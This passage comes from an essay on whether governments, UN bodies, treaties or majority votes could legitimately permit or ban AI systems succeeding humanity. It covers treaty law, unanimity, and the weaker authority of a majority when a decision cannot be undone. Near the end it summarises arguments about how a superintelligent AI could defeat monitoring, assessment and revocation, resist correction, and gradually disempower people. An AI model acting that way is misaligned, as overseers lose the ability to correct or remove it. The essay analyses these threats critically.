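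The chairs also noted that governments still differed on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). EJIL: Talk! found similar divisions in the written statements. The European Union, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI grounded in human rights law, while the Group of 77 and China, a large bloc of developing countries, did not mention human rights. The statements also contained very little on which forum should stop AI from becoming a danger to peace or security.

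One of the chairs, Estonia's Rein Tammsaar, called the risks "very real" but said that governments should not "stop the innovation" (Donmez 2026, *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm*). Annalena Baerbock, then the Assembly's president, told an audience in Geneva that agreement among 193 states was "almost impossible" and urged governments to protect children without waiting for it.

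The next Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Its chairs, from South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis, must consult governments and seek "common understandings" on priorities for governing AI. These will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact in September 2027, when the Assembly may also decide whether the panel and the Dialogue continue. The founding resolution gives neither the panel nor the Dialogue the power to authorise or forbid the development of an AI system.

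### The Declaration on Future Generations

The Assembly has also made promises to people not yet born. On 22 September 2024 it adopted the Declaration on Future Generations as an annex to the Pact for the Future, an agreement on reforming international cooperation. Russia proposed a last-minute amendment to the Pact, but members voted 143 to 7, with 15 abstentions, not to consider it. They then adopted the Pact, including the declaration, without a vote.

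The declaration defines future generations as all generations that do not yet exist and "who will inherit this planet". In it, governments recognise that what people do now has an "intergenerational multiplier effect", and commit to taking the interests of future people into account. They agreed to review progress at a high-level meeting in the Assembly's 83rd session, which begins in 2028. The declaration is not legally binding, and it gives future people no representative who could vote on or veto a decision.

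The declaration does not address succession, and its general wording does not settle the question, because the negotiators had not considered it. An opponent of succession could argue that a government cannot safeguard people's interests and also let AI systems take the planet those people were supposed to inherit. This seems the most natural reading of the declaration, since the governments were almost certainly thinking of humans. Bentham's Bulldog could answer that digital minds would be a future generation too.

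### Whether governments can give this consent

The best argument for the Assembly is that it exists and includes nearly every country. Small states can speak there on formally equal terms with the United States and China, which they could not do in an agreement run by those two. The Center on International Cooperation, a research centre at New York University, sees universality as the source of the UN's legitimacy on AI. In *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), it also concedes that universality makes it hard for countries to get beyond "the lowest common denominator".

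The Assembly's recommendations have sometimes made government policies harder to defend. In 1960 it declared by 89 votes to none, with nine abstentions, that colonial rule should end. The declaration made colonial powers much easier to criticise and gave independence movements something to cite, though it did not free any colony by itself. A clear resolution against AI succession might likewise give critics something to cite against a company that claimed to be building humanity's successors for everyone's benefit.

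The 1960 declaration is a weak precedent for permitting succession, because it affirmed that peoples had a right to govern themselves, whereas permission would let governments give that right away. Locke's objection to a world parliament applies here too. A government cannot give its delegate a power that its people never gave it, and adding up 193 votes does not create that power. The Charter doesn't provide it either, because the states that joined the UN agreed to an organisation for cooperation among themselves, and nobody asked their citizens about replacing humanity.

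The mandate problem is much smaller for a ban, as it is with a world parliament. A resolution against succession would only ask governments to regulate companies in their own territory, which they already have the power to do. Governments would still have to turn the resolution into a treaty or national laws to make the ban binding.

The Assembly could also ask the International Court of Justice whether governments may lawfully permit succession. In 2023 it asked the court about states' duties on climate change, after a campaign led by Vanuatu, which has about 330,000 people. The court answered in 2025. An opinion on succession would be only advisory, but it would make it harder for any government to claim that the law doesn't cover the matter.

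If governments wanted the Assembly to express a view on succession, the form of the vote would matter. A sentence about "embracing the transition to advanced AI" on page 30 of a long resolution could easily pass by consensus, and a company could later cite it as the agreement of 193 countries. A recorded vote on a separate text would at least show citizens what their government supported, so they could hold it responsible.

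## The agreement of every state: treaties, ratification and hold-outs

A government that joins a treaty takes on legal duties, whereas it seldom commits to anything by letting a General Assembly resolution pass. If every state joined a treaty on AI succession, no government could complain that others had outvoted it, but requiring every state's agreement would give each one a veto.

### How a treaty comes to bind a state

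The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) contains most of the rules for making treaties. Governments first negotiate a text and adopt it. Every state taking part must normally agree, though at an international conference two thirds of those present and voting are enough. Adoption settles the wording but does not yet bind anyone.

States usually sign the treaty next. A state that signs a major treaty can normally still decide not to join, but in the meantime it must not do anything that would defeat the treaty's purpose. A government that had signed a ban on building humanity's successors could not lawfully rush to finish one before the ban took effect, unless it first made clear that it no longer meant to join.

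A state consents to a treaty by ratifying it, and each country decides who must approve ratification at home. An American president needs the approval of two thirds of the Senate, while a dictator may not need anyone's approval.

Some states ratify a treaty with a reservation, a statement that excludes or changes part of the treaty as it applies to them. A treaty can prohibit reservations, and a ban on succession would need to do so because a military power might otherwise join with an exemption for national defence.

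A treaty enters into force once it meets its own conditions, often a certain number of ratifications. If it sets none, every state that negotiated it must ratify first. Many treaties also let parties leave. To leave the nuclear test ban treaty, a state must give six months' notice and explain which "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its "supreme interests", according to Peace and Health Blog's *30 years later the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)* (2026). A similar clause in a ban on succession could let a party leave and start building. Parties could also leave a treaty permitting succession, but by then leaving might make no difference.

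A treaty creates no duties or rights for a state outside it unless that state agrees. The main exception is that a treaty's rule can become customary international law, which develops from what states generally do because they believe the law requires it. If 192 states ratified a treaty permitting succession, AI systems would also replace the people of the 193rd state, which had not agreed to it.

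The rules on amendment would help opponents of succession. Suppose nearly every state joined a treaty banning succession, and most of them later amended it to permit succession. Unless the treaty provided otherwise, the amendment would not bind a party that rejected it. The original text would still govern relations between that party and the rest, so the others would still be obliged to that party to observe the ban. They could withdraw from the treaty, but only openly.

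### Consensus on pandemics

The World Health Organization's Pandemic Agreement shows how far adoption by consensus, without a formal objection, can fall short of unanimity.

Governments spent more than three years negotiating the WHO Pandemic Agreement after COVID-19. Near the end, they disagreed about whether anyone could force companies to share the know-how for making vaccines and drugs. They settled this with a footnote defining the phrase "as mutually agreed". In the text published by WHO (2025), the phrase means "willingly undertaken" and on mutually agreed terms, without affecting duties under other agreements.

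The World Health Assembly was ready to adopt the WHO Pandemic Agreement by consensus in May 2025 when Slovakia unexpectedly demanded a vote. Greenup and Morich's *The Pandemic Agreement is Adopted* (2025) reports that Slovakia's prime minister claimed the agreement violated national sovereignty. A committee approved the text by 124 votes to none, with 11 abstentions. Only 64% of the WHO's 194 members voted in favour, and 59 neither voted nor abstained. IISD's *WHO Member States Adopt Pandemic Agreement* (2025) lists Russia, Italy, Iran and Israel among those abstaining and reports that the United States took no part. The full Assembly adopted the agreement by consensus the next day.

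Governments had also left for later one of the hardest parts of the pandemic agreement, an annex that would require countries to share samples and data on dangerous pathogens quickly in return for fair access to the resulting vaccines, tests and treatments (Ananthan, 2026, *WHO delays pandemic treaty amid pathogen-sharing dispute*). Countries cannot sign the agreement until the Assembly adopts the annex, and the agreement then needs 60 ratifications.

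The World Health Assembly (2025) told a working group to submit the annex by May 2026. The group could not agree in time, and the Assembly extended the talks to May 2027, with the option of a special session in 2026 (WHO's *Seventy-ninth World Health Assembly*, 2026). Another round ended without consensus in September. Ramakrishnan (2026) reports in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* that a few delegations said there was no reason to rush, given the stakes. In November governments said they still aimed to finish by May 2027 (WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026). Even if they do, the first signature will come more than five years after the decision to negotiate.

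This is partly a dispute about fairness. Countries have yet to agree on a system that benefits everyone "instead of just the developed nations", according to the Hindustan Times' *WHO chief seeks early adoption of pathogen access system* (2026). Poorer countries have pathogen samples that drug companies elsewhere need, and they would lose much of their bargaining power if they promised them before discussing vaccines. A treaty on AI could face the same difficulty. Countries that gave up the chance to build advanced AI would reasonably want to know how they would benefit from the AI that remained.

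### The ozone treaty and the nuclear test ban

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, shows that every state can join a treaty. It has 198 parties, including all 193 UN members and the European Union.

The Montreal Protocol took effect in 1989 without waiting for every state to ratify it. It needed ratification by at least 11 parties that together accounted for two thirds of the world's consumption of the ozone-depleting chemicals it controlled. It restricted trade in those chemicals with countries that had not joined, which gave them a reason to join. From 1990 a fund helped developing countries pay for substitutes. By 2009 every country then in the UN had joined.

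The parties to the Montreal Protocol can also tighten it without unanimity. A two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both developing and developed countries can speed up the phase-out of a chemical already covered, and the change binds even the countries that voted against it. Every state agreed to this rule when it joined the protocol.

The nuclear test ban treaty has nearly as many supporters but is still not in force. India blocked the text during negotiations in the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which works by consensus. Supporters bypassed this veto by taking the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it in September 1996 by 158 votes to 3. However, Reaching Critical Will's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)* explains that the treaty cannot take effect until all 44 listed states with nuclear reactors ratify it, and India is on that list.

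By July 2026 the treaty had 188 signatories and 179 ratifications, according to the CTBTO's *Tonga ratifies CTBT completing treaty universalisation* (2026). Nine of the 44 required ratifications were missing: those of China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United States (Islands Business' *Tonga ratifies global nuclear test ban treaty in Pacific milestone*). These nine countries hold about 47% of the world's population, according to UN estimates.

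*Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, an entry in the Dutch government's treaty database, shows that five of the nine signed in 1996 but have never ratified. The US Senate rejected the treaty by 51 votes to 48 in 1999. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, Russia ratified it in 2000 but revoked its ratification in 2023, citing the American failure to ratify.

The list made sense because a test ban without the countries most likely to test would not achieve much. The treaty has had some effect without being in force. Its organisation runs 307 of a planned 337 monitoring facilities, and from 1999 to 2025 North Korea was the only country that openly exploded a nuclear device. A treaty against succession would raise the same choice about the United States and China. Either could block the treaty if both had to ratify it, but if neither had to, it might take effect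 without restraining the leading developers.

### A body that acts for mankind

The International Seabed Authority already has a legal mandate to act for the whole species. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, adopted in 1982, makes the minerals of the deep seabed beyond national limits the "common heritage of mankind". It vests the rights to them in "mankind as a whole", on whose behalf the Authority acts. The Authority has about 170 members and grants companies contracts to explore for minerals. A council of 36 states approves the contracts, by consensus if possible and otherwise by vote.

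The Authority has a narrow mandate, more like a trustee's than an owner's. It may let companies extract minerals and must arrange for humanity to share the benefits, but the convention forbids it to sell or give away the seabed's resources themselves. Governments could similarly let an AI authority license AI systems "on behalf of mankind" but forbid it to give away control of humanity's future.

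A small state can have a lot of influence in such a body, especially if a company backs it. Nauru, which has about 12,000 people, sponsors a subsidiary of The Metals Company, a Canadian mining firm. In 2021 Nauru invoked a clause that gave the Authority two years to finish its mining rules, but the Authority missed the deadline.

The United States has never joined the convention. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up mining permits under a 1980 American law, including permits for the seabed beyond any country's jurisdiction. The Metals Company's American subsidiary applied for one within days. Leticia Carvalho, the Authority's secretary-general, objected that the ban on mining outside the convention binds every state, including those that have not ratified it.

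Under the Vienna Convention, the United States can argue that a treaty does not bind countries that have not joined it, while Carvalho can argue that the seabed rule binds them as customary law. American diplomats voted for a 1970 General Assembly declaration that called the seabed the common heritage of mankind, but later American governments treated mining there as a freedom open to all. An authority for AI could face a similar challenge if a country with a leading AI company chose not to join.

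These four treaties set very different conditions for taking effect.

| Treaty | Condition for entering into force | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | 11 ratifications covering two thirds of consumption | In force since 1989, with 198 parties |
| Law of the Sea Convention, 1982 | 60 ratifications | In force since 1994, with about 170 parties |
| Nuclear test ban, 1996 | Ratification by 44 listed states | Not in force, with 9 of the 44 missing |
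| Pandemic Agreement, 2025 | Adoption of the annex, then 60 ratifications | Not yet open for signature |

### The odds of 193 yeses

A treaty that required every state's agreement would set a harder condition than any of these. If each of n states independently agrees with probability p, the chance that all agree is pⁿ.

| Chance that each state agrees | Chance that all 193 agree |
|---|---|
| 99.9% | 82% |
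| 99% | 14% |
| 95% | 1 in 20,000 |
| 90% | 1 in 680 million |

For an even chance of unanimity, each state would have to be about 99.6% likely to agree. Under a two-thirds rule, the chance of reaching the required 129 votes would be about 85% even if each state were only 70% likely to agree.

Governments follow allies, copy neighbours and respond to the same news, so their decisions are not independent and unanimity is more likely than the formula implies. If states moved in ten independent blocs, each with a 95% chance of agreeing, all ten would agree about 60% of the time. Countries may also join because others have, as they did when the Montreal Protocol restricted trade with non-members.

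Bargaining can also make unanimity less likely. Once 192 states have agreed, the last state's signature is worth as much to them as the whole treaty. Suppose a treaty would benefit every state by $1 billion. The last state could demand almost $192 billion from the others. If ten states held out for $20 billion each, their demands would total $200 billion, more than the $183 billion the other 183 states stood to gain, and the treaty would fail even though it would have benefited every state.

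Some hold-outs want payment, but others refuse out of conviction. A government that thought succession was a sin would not change its mind for $20 billion, and if it did, its people might reasonably feel that it had sold them. Threatening hold-outs is no better than paying them. Under the Vienna Convention, a treaty is void if a state joined because of an unlawful threat or use of force, but the text does not clearly cover economic pressure. Sanctions could therefore produce 193 valid ratifications of a treaty permitting succession, some of them from governments that agreed only to keep their economies running.

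Even the number 193 is open to argument. It leaves out Taiwan, whose factories make most of the world's most advanced chips.

### Why anyone would want unanimity

The Swedish economist Knut Wicksell gave a classic argument for unanimity in 1896. He reasoned that if a public project is worth more than it costs, some division of the taxes must leave everyone better off. If nobody can find a division that nearly all accept, the project is probably not worth the money. He therefore proposed that parliament vote on each project and its taxes together, and that approval require approximate unanimity, such as five sixths, because full unanimity would let a few members obstruct everything.

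In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock asked which voting rule a person would choose before knowing what the votes would be about. If a decision needs the agreement of k people out of N, she faces external costs, E(k), which are the harms that other people's decisions may do to her. These fall as k rises and reach zero at unanimity, because she can then veto anything that would hurt her. But the costs of reaching a decision, D(k), rise with k, and they rise steeply near unanimity because almost everyone's agreement is needed and each person can bargain over it. She should choose the k that minimizes E(k) + D(k).

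The best rule therefore depends on the subject. A simple majority is enough to choose the colour of the town hall. Buchanan and Tullock thought a person would want something much closer to unanimity for decisions that could take away someone's life or property. People could lose as much from permission for succession as from any other decision, which is a strong argument for requiring very wide agreement.

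But they had individuals in mind, and a treaty with 193 ratifications is unanimous only among governments. If one adult in a million objected, about 5,800 people would still not have consented.

### The Polish veto and the status quo

The Polish–Lithuanian parliament, the Sejm, shows how requiring everyone's agreement can paralyse a government. Under the *liberum veto*, a single deputy could end a session and cancel everything it had passed. A deputy first broke up a session this way in 1652. Foreign powers and rival nobles bribed deputies to use the veto, and during the thirty-year reign of Augustus III only one Sejm passed any laws. Reformers abolished the veto in 1791, but neighbouring powers had already taken part of the country, and they took the rest by 1795.

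The veto was meant to protect each noble from laws he had not accepted, but it let outsiders paralyse the state cheaply. If a ban on succession needed the agreement of all 193 states, an AI company would need to win over only one to block it. Tuvalu's economy produces about $60 million a year, a small sum for a large technology company.

Unanimity also favours the default outcome, even more strongly than a two-thirds rule does. The philosopher Brian Barry illustrated this in *Political Argument* (1965) with strangers in a railway compartment that has no sign about smoking. If they must all agree to change the default, a single smoker can block a ban where smoking is allowed, and a single objector can keep a ban in place where it is not. When the default is unjust, unanimity protects it, as a rule requiring slaveholders' consent to abolition would have protected slavery. Wicksell recognised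 a version of this problem, and thought his rule gave just results only if the existing distribution of property was already just.

Favouring the status quo is a merit if people can still change course later, if the existing situation does not seriously wrong anyone, and if refusing the change actually leaves things as they are. A refusal to permit succession clearly meets the first condition, because people who say no this year can say yes in ten years. The second condition is more controversial. Bentham's Bulldog would argue that continued human control may lead to the neglect of digital minds, and people with fatal diseases might object to waiting for cures that superhuman AI could find. But those cures would not obviously require humanity to give up its future.

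The third condition causes the most trouble, because a veto over permission stops nobody if no ban is in force. A unanimity rule for permission therefore makes sense only alongside a ban that governments can adopt and enforce without unanimity. The different thresholds seem justified because the two decisions carry different risks, provided that governments can later lift the ban, though someone who wants the same threshold for both might call this unfair.

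### Whether governments' consent is enough

*The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), by the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane, argues against the common view that an international institution is legitimate if states created it by the proper legal procedures. Even if all 193 governments ratified a treaty permitting succession, without bribes or threats, Buchanan and Keohane would not accept that this made it legitimate.

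Their main objection is that many governments are undemocratic and violate their citizens' basic rights. When such a government signs, there is no reason to think that its people have consented. Weak states may also sign because refusing would harm them too much. Even in a democracy, the legislature and the ministry stand between voters and the official at an international meeting, and voters may have little control over what that official does.

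Buchanan and Keohane would still require the ongoing consent of democratic states, since those governments have some claim to speak for their people. In their view, an institution must also not seriously violate basic human rights, must deliver benefits that feasible alternatives would not, and must broadly follow its own procedures and goals. It must give outsiders enough information to hold it to account and to question its goals.

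An institution that enforced a ban on succession could plausibly meet this standard. Citizens and campaigners could examine its record, argue about its limits and press governments to change them, and democracies could withdraw their consent. The standard is poorly suited to permitting succession, because ongoing consent requires that people can still withdraw it. Buchanan and Keohane designed their standard for institutions such as the World Trade Organization, which people can reform or abandon.

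Buchanan and Keohane's standard still leaves room for dictators to join useful treaties. They wanted a standard that real institutions could meet, and they rejected full global democracy as a requirement because it was not feasible.

### Starting without everyone

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues is intended to achieve global participation, but it would start with a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would bring in other countries over time by offering them security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses.

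The coalition would eventually need to cover almost every country. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next developer might catch up in a couple of years.

The coalition would start with export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment for countries that stayed outside, and could then use sanctions and visa bans. If a country or group still tried to build superintelligence, coalition members could take further steps to disrupt the project.

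The Montreal Protocol is a precedent for the milder measures. A country that refuses to sell chips to outsiders is mostly controlling its own exports, and does not claim that the treaty binds the outsiders. An attack on a foreign data centre would be much harder to justify, since the UN Charter forbids states from using force except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation.

The coalition's best defence would be that it was preventing harm. If a tenant starts a fire in a shared building, the neighbours may stop him without consulting every resident. Similarly, the coalition could be justified in restraining a country that had agreed to nothing, if the danger were serious and the measures were no harsher than necessary. But this would not entitle the coalition to make drastic decisions for everyone, just as stopping the fire would not entitle the neighbours to demolish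 the building.

This matters when the coalition considers ending the halt. The draft leaves the exact conditions open, but Scher and colleagues suggest they might include a years-long record of solving problems in AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims people intend), an established consensus that the methods work, and a globally monitored project to develop AI with due caution. They do not list the consent of the public or of other states. Meeting those conditions might show that superintelligence was safe to build, but the council would still need separate authority to permit AI succession.

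## Why majority rule loses authority when a decision cannot be undone

People who lose a vote can usually try again, which gives them a good reason to accept the result. The German sociologist Claus Offe and the Spanish political scientist Juan Linz both thought that majority rule depends heavily on this second chance. If a vote on AI succession led to AI systems taking over humanity's future, nobody would get another chance to decide.

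### The argument and its missing premise

Linz's *Democracy's Time Constraints* (1998) describes democracy as government *pro tempore*, or government for a limited time. Voters grant power only until the next election, so the losers can wait for their turn instead of fighting. Offe's *Political Legitimation through Majority Rule?* (1983) asks under what conditions a majority can bind a minority. One of his worries is nuclear waste, which will affect how people live for thousands of years, no matter how they vote.

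Guggenberger and Offe published a similar argument in *Politik aus der Basis* (1983), four days after West Germany's parliament voted to accept new American nuclear missiles. In their view, majority decisions are always provisional, an election gives the winners a mandate limited in time and subject, and nobody may "change the world" with 51% of the vote.

Put as simply as possible, the argument runs as follows.

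1. Losers should accept a majority's decision because they may win later and change it.
2. An irreversible decision takes that chance away.
3. Losers have no other sufficient reason to accept it.
4. So an ordinary majority does not bind them to an irreversible decision.

The conclusion follows only if losers have no other sufficient reason to accept the decision, but people who make this argument often leave that premise out.

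The claim about winning later has a selfish version and a fair one. The selfish version explains why losers accept results, but not why they ought to. It assumes that losers compare waiting with fighting. Suppose a party has a 40% chance of winning each of the next four elections. If it accepts defeat today, it can expect to govern for 1.6 of those four terms. If it rebels and has a 25% chance of seizing power for all four, it can expect only one term, even leaving aside the deaths a rebellion would cause. But if today's winners can settle the matter permanently, waiting is worth nothing and rebellion looks better.

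The fair version does give them a duty. If two children share a bicycle and one rides it today, the other should let her, because he gets it tomorrow. If she sells it on her day, he loses his turn, and the arrangement that obliged him to wait no longer holds.

### Losers who would never have won

One objection is that the losers already had their fair share of power when they voted. On Christiano's theory, that equal say is enough to bind them without a second chance. This also explains why small minorities have to obey the law. Finland's Swedish-speaking party wins about one vote in twenty and will never have a majority, but its supporters still have to obey the laws parliament passes.

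The best reply is that such minorities sometimes win. The Swedish-speaking party has sat in most Finnish governments since the Second World War, so its voters lose on some subjects and get their way on others. Christiano himself thinks democratic authority weakens when the same minority loses on nearly everything. After a complete handover to AI systems, the people who opposed it could not make up for their defeat by winning on other subjects, because humans would no longer decide those either.

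Christiano's theory therefore supports much the same conclusion as Offe's. A vote for succession would end everybody's equal say, the one thing he says a majority may not destroy. It would also bind the winners, who could not reverse the decision if they changed their minds.

### Wars, dams and nuclear waste

Governments regularly make irreversible decisions, often with only a small parliamentary majority. They fight wars that kill people, build dams that flood valleys and allow new farms that wipe out species. If irreversibility cancelled a majority's authority, hardly any important decision would be binding.

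*Rationalität, Demokratie und Reversibilität* (Andrae 2017), a study of reversible decisions in democracies, distinguishes repealing a law from undoing its effects. It also distinguishes effects that are strictly irreversible from those that would take so much to undo that nobody does it. Andrae quotes the political scientist Adam Przeworski's remark that "the essential feature of democracy is that nothing is decided definitively", and points out that this means little unless people can undo a law's effects as well as repeal it.

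A decision to build a dam can usually be reversed, but doing so is expensive. The US Congress let San Francisco flood the Hetch Hetchy valley in 1913, and some Californians still want to drain it. In 2012 they got a local vote on planning for this, and lost with 23%. They may never win, but they were still able to put the question to voters 99 years after Congress made its decision.

German nuclear power is a harder case because protesters objected not only to the permanence of the waste but also to how Germany made decisions in general. In the 1990s the government sent trains of radioactive waste to a store at Gorleben in Lower Saxony. *Conflicting conceptualisations of ‘democracy’ in the German Bundestag during the anti-nuclear demonstrations* (Kaarkoski, 2018) describes how Angela Merkel, then environment minister, defended the trains as safe, while her coalition stressed that a parliamentary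 majority had approved the policy. Tens of thousands of demonstrators and 30,000 police officers and border guards met the third train in March 1997.

The opponents of nuclear power later won. The Greens joined the government in 1998, and Germany closed its last reactors in 2023. But gaining power over energy policy did not let them get rid of the existing waste, which will remain a problem for thousands of years. In 2001, with a Green environment minister in office, two more trains brought German waste back to Gorleben from a reprocessing plant in France.

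These cases show that Offe's argument is too strong if it covers every decision with permanent effects. It is much more convincing when a decision takes away people's ability to govern themselves. The opponents of a war can remove the government that started it, make peace and pay pensions to the widows. Germans who never wanted nuclear power can decide where to bury the waste. If giving AIs permanent power turned out to be a mistake, people could not respond in these ways.

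Even a technically reversible succession might leave humans without this power. Andrae notes that scientists may one day recreate extinct species. AI successors might likewise be able to recreate humans, or return power to them, but the AIs would decide whether to do so, so opponents of succession would not have regained the chance they lost.

### Other reasons to accept defeat

Losers may accept a result for reasons unrelated to the next vote. Vobruba (2006), in *The Limits of Legitimation*, names two preconditions for this: a collective identity and a calculation of interests. Losers might accept a decision because they belong to the same nation as the winners, or because they expect to benefit from keeping the peace.

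Shared identity can lead people to accept very large decisions they voted against. In 2006, 55.5% of voters in Montenegro chose to leave the union with Serbia, just above the 55% threshold the European Union had insisted on. The losers could not easily restore the union, since Serbia would have had to agree, but most of them accepted the result. They also remained citizens of Montenegro with the same vote as everyone else.

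Guggenberger and Offe thought a majority's right to rule comes from an existing community with a shared identity. Without such a community, an outvoted minority may secede or reject the result as fraudulent, according to Chaloupek's *Herausforderungen der Demokratie* (2004), a review of the book that reprints Offe's essay. Humanity as a whole has little of this shared identity.

Self-interest is probably the more powerful motive. People might accept succession by AIs because the AIs made them rich, or because resistance was hopeless. But bribes and threats can also produce acceptance, and neither gives the winners a right to take over.

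The most serious alternative justification for majority rule is prior agreement, but nobody has agreed to abide by a majority vote on succession. If everyone had freely promised to do so, the losers could hardly complain that they had no second chance, because they would have known this when they promised. Asking the world to approve the rule by majority vote would raise the same problem, since the people who lost that vote would not have promised anything.

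Requiring a supermajority is a sensible safeguard, but it does not quite solve the problem. If 90% of humanity approved succession, far fewer people would lose than under an ordinary majority, and the winners would be less likely to have acted on a passing mood. The remaining 10% would still have no chance to reverse the decision.

Offe wanted to keep majority rule but supplement it. Chaloupek lists federal procedures, decentralisation and more proportional arrangements among Offe's suggestions. Guggenberger and Offe also observed that as communities become more divided, bargaining tends to replace the "guillotine" of a majority vote. Bentham's Bulldog's suggestion to leave humans the solar system is such a bargain. Opponents would keep a place to govern themselves, but only as long as the AIs respected the border.

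### Refusal and approval

On Offe's argument, people who lose a vote usually have reason to accept the result because they can campaign for another vote. Supporters of AI succession would still have that reason if a majority refused it, but opponents would not if a majority approved it and somebody carried out the decision.

Andrae describes the same asymmetry in general terms. A society that picks a reversible option can usually move to the irreversible one later, but it cannot move back. The danger begins when people carry out the irreversible option, and until then they can still withdraw their approval.

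Supporters of succession might call this unfair, since a bare majority could block succession but not approve it. But reopening the question favours them in the long run, because they need to win only once, however many times they have lost before.

However, a ban on succession would lose much of its advantage over permission if no later generation could lift it. In practice a ban is still easier to escape, because people can break or amend a law that was meant to be permanent. Andrae mentions, for example, that North Carolina's constitution of 1776 declared that its bill of rights "ought never to be violated". But it might be much harder to escape a world government that had built a permanent surveillance system to enforce the ban.

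Refusing is sometimes irreversible too. Suppose an engineered plague were about to kill everyone, and only AI successors could preserve anything of human civilisation. Waiting a year would then be as final as approving the successors. The same would be true if a hostile group were about to build much worse successors and nobody could stop it. If both answers are final, neither side can tell the other to wait for the next vote, and people have to judge which outcome is better.

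Such emergencies are possible, but people who want approval have an obvious motive to declare one. They should have to show that the deadline is real and that no reversible measure would work in time. If the danger comes from a rival's AI project, stopping that project is the more natural response. If it comes from a plague, people could use AI to develop a vaccine without giving it control of everything else.

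Waiting can also lead to deaths. About 60 million people die each year, and if successors could prevent a tenth of those deaths, about 60 million people would die preventable deaths during a ten-year delay. For them the refusal would be irreversible, even though supporters of succession as a group could still win a later vote.

A better reply is that refusal would take the future from some people, while approval would take political control from everyone, including all later generations. Even so, the delay may not always be worth the deaths. A refusal may be within the majority's rights and still be a terrible mistake, especially if the benefits of succession are near certain and very large.

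Politicians may also prefer the irreversible choice for bad reasons. Andrae observes that leaders often want to leave a legacy, and that irreversible choices can bring benefits sooner, as nuclear power may have done by making electricity cheaper. Creating humanity's successors would give a leader a legacy, but might leave no voters to oppose the decision afterward.

### Whether people could take power back

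Supporters of a handover could try to answer Offe's argument by proposing a legal right to take back control, like the one Bentham's Bulldog recommends, which would give opponents their second chance.

Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, gives the most detailed reasons for doubting that this would work. He considers an arrangement far more cautious than succession, in which a superintelligent AI would have authority over one defined area, such as checking that countries obey a treaty. Human institutions could suspend or end its role, and would have to renew it periodically.

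Democracies already delegate power to experts, for example in central banks. According to Rost, this works because people can do three things.

- Monitor: legislators can see what inflation is and question the bank's governor.
- Assess: with help from economists, they can judge whether the bank did its job well.
- Revoke: they can replace the governor or change the bank's mandate.

A superintelligent AI would threaten all three safeguards at once. It might give reasons nobody could follow, change the world so much that nobody could tell what would have happened otherwise, and influence the measurements people used to judge it. Even if a central bank is secretive, legislators can still replace its leaders. With a superintelligent AI, Rost argues, the safeguards would fail together because they all depend on people's ability to judge the AI independently.

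People could remove the AI only if it let them. AI researchers call this willingness to accept correction and shutdown corrigibility. Rost sees three obvious ways to get it. The AI might value human control, but researchers don't yet know how to make an AI reliably hold the right values. Its design might make resistance impossible, but nobody has shown how to do this with such a capable system. Or it might be too weak to resist, but then it would not be superintelligent. Rost's fourth possibility is that the AI decides for itself that accepting correction is the best way to govern.

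Rost classifies the failure of corrigibility as a problem that technical progress might fix, though he notes that this is open to dispute. He also assumes a single AI, but several AIs that checked one another might be safer. Humans could perhaps judge an AI by its results in a narrow field without understanding its reasoning.

All this makes a reasonable case for trying limited delegation, but gives little support for treating a full handover as reversible. If the fourth possibility came true, opponents could win a vote and the AIs would step down, but only because the AIs chose to, as people would have no way to force them. People would also need to be able to run the courts, farms and power stations again, and after fifty years few of them might know how.

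### If nobody ever decides

The argument assumes that someone makes a decision. Jan Kulveit and colleagues give a reason to doubt this in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they depend on human workers, consumers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AIs gradually took over these roles, institutions would have less incentive to respond to what people want. In Chin and colleagues' summary, humans end up "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes".

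No single step would look like succession. Suppose a government automates 5% of its remaining human-run work each year. After twenty years people would still run 36% of the original work, and after fifty years less than 8%. A minister could reverse any one year's change with modest effort, but reversing all fifty might be impossible. That would fit Andrae's description of a decision that is irreversible in practice, except that nobody would have decided on the overall change.

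Democratic approval of each step would not prevent this. Rost describes how legislatures might keep giving an AI new powers because it had done well with the old ones. The AI might also exceed its powers in a crisis and get approval afterwards, or expand its powers because the border between policy areas is unclear. Voters might support every extension without ever having chosen the overall result.

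A single vote on "succession" might well come too early to be meaningful or too late to affect the outcome, but a procedure for consent could still let people govern particular steps, such as whether an AI may command troops, give final judgments in court or write laws that no human has to approve. A world body could limit these powers and make each grant of power expire unless humans renewed it.

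Renewal alone would not be enough if people had become too dependent on AI to refuse. Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set goals, including new ones, and reliably achieve them. They stress that humans can lose control without AIs gaining it. A procedure should therefore test what people can still do, not only whether an AI has taken over. For example, a government might have to run its tax office without AI for a month every few years, and delegate nothing further to AI if it failed.

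Such tests would be expensive, and a country that carried them out alone might fall behind its rivals. Countries would probably need to agree on them together, and they would have to start testing while their officials could still pass.

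## Delays, repeated ratification and cooling-off periods

People might be unable to vote again after AI succession, so they could vote on it more than once beforehand. Some constitutions and treaties already delay decisions that are hard to reverse. Some require a later parliament or the public to confirm the decision, and others postpone it until people know more.

### Sweden and Denmark

To amend Sweden's constitution, the country's parliament, the Riksdag, must approve the same text twice, with a general election in between.

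1. The Riksdag votes for the amendment, which then waits until after the election. Normally the proposal must reach the Riksdag at least nine months before election day.
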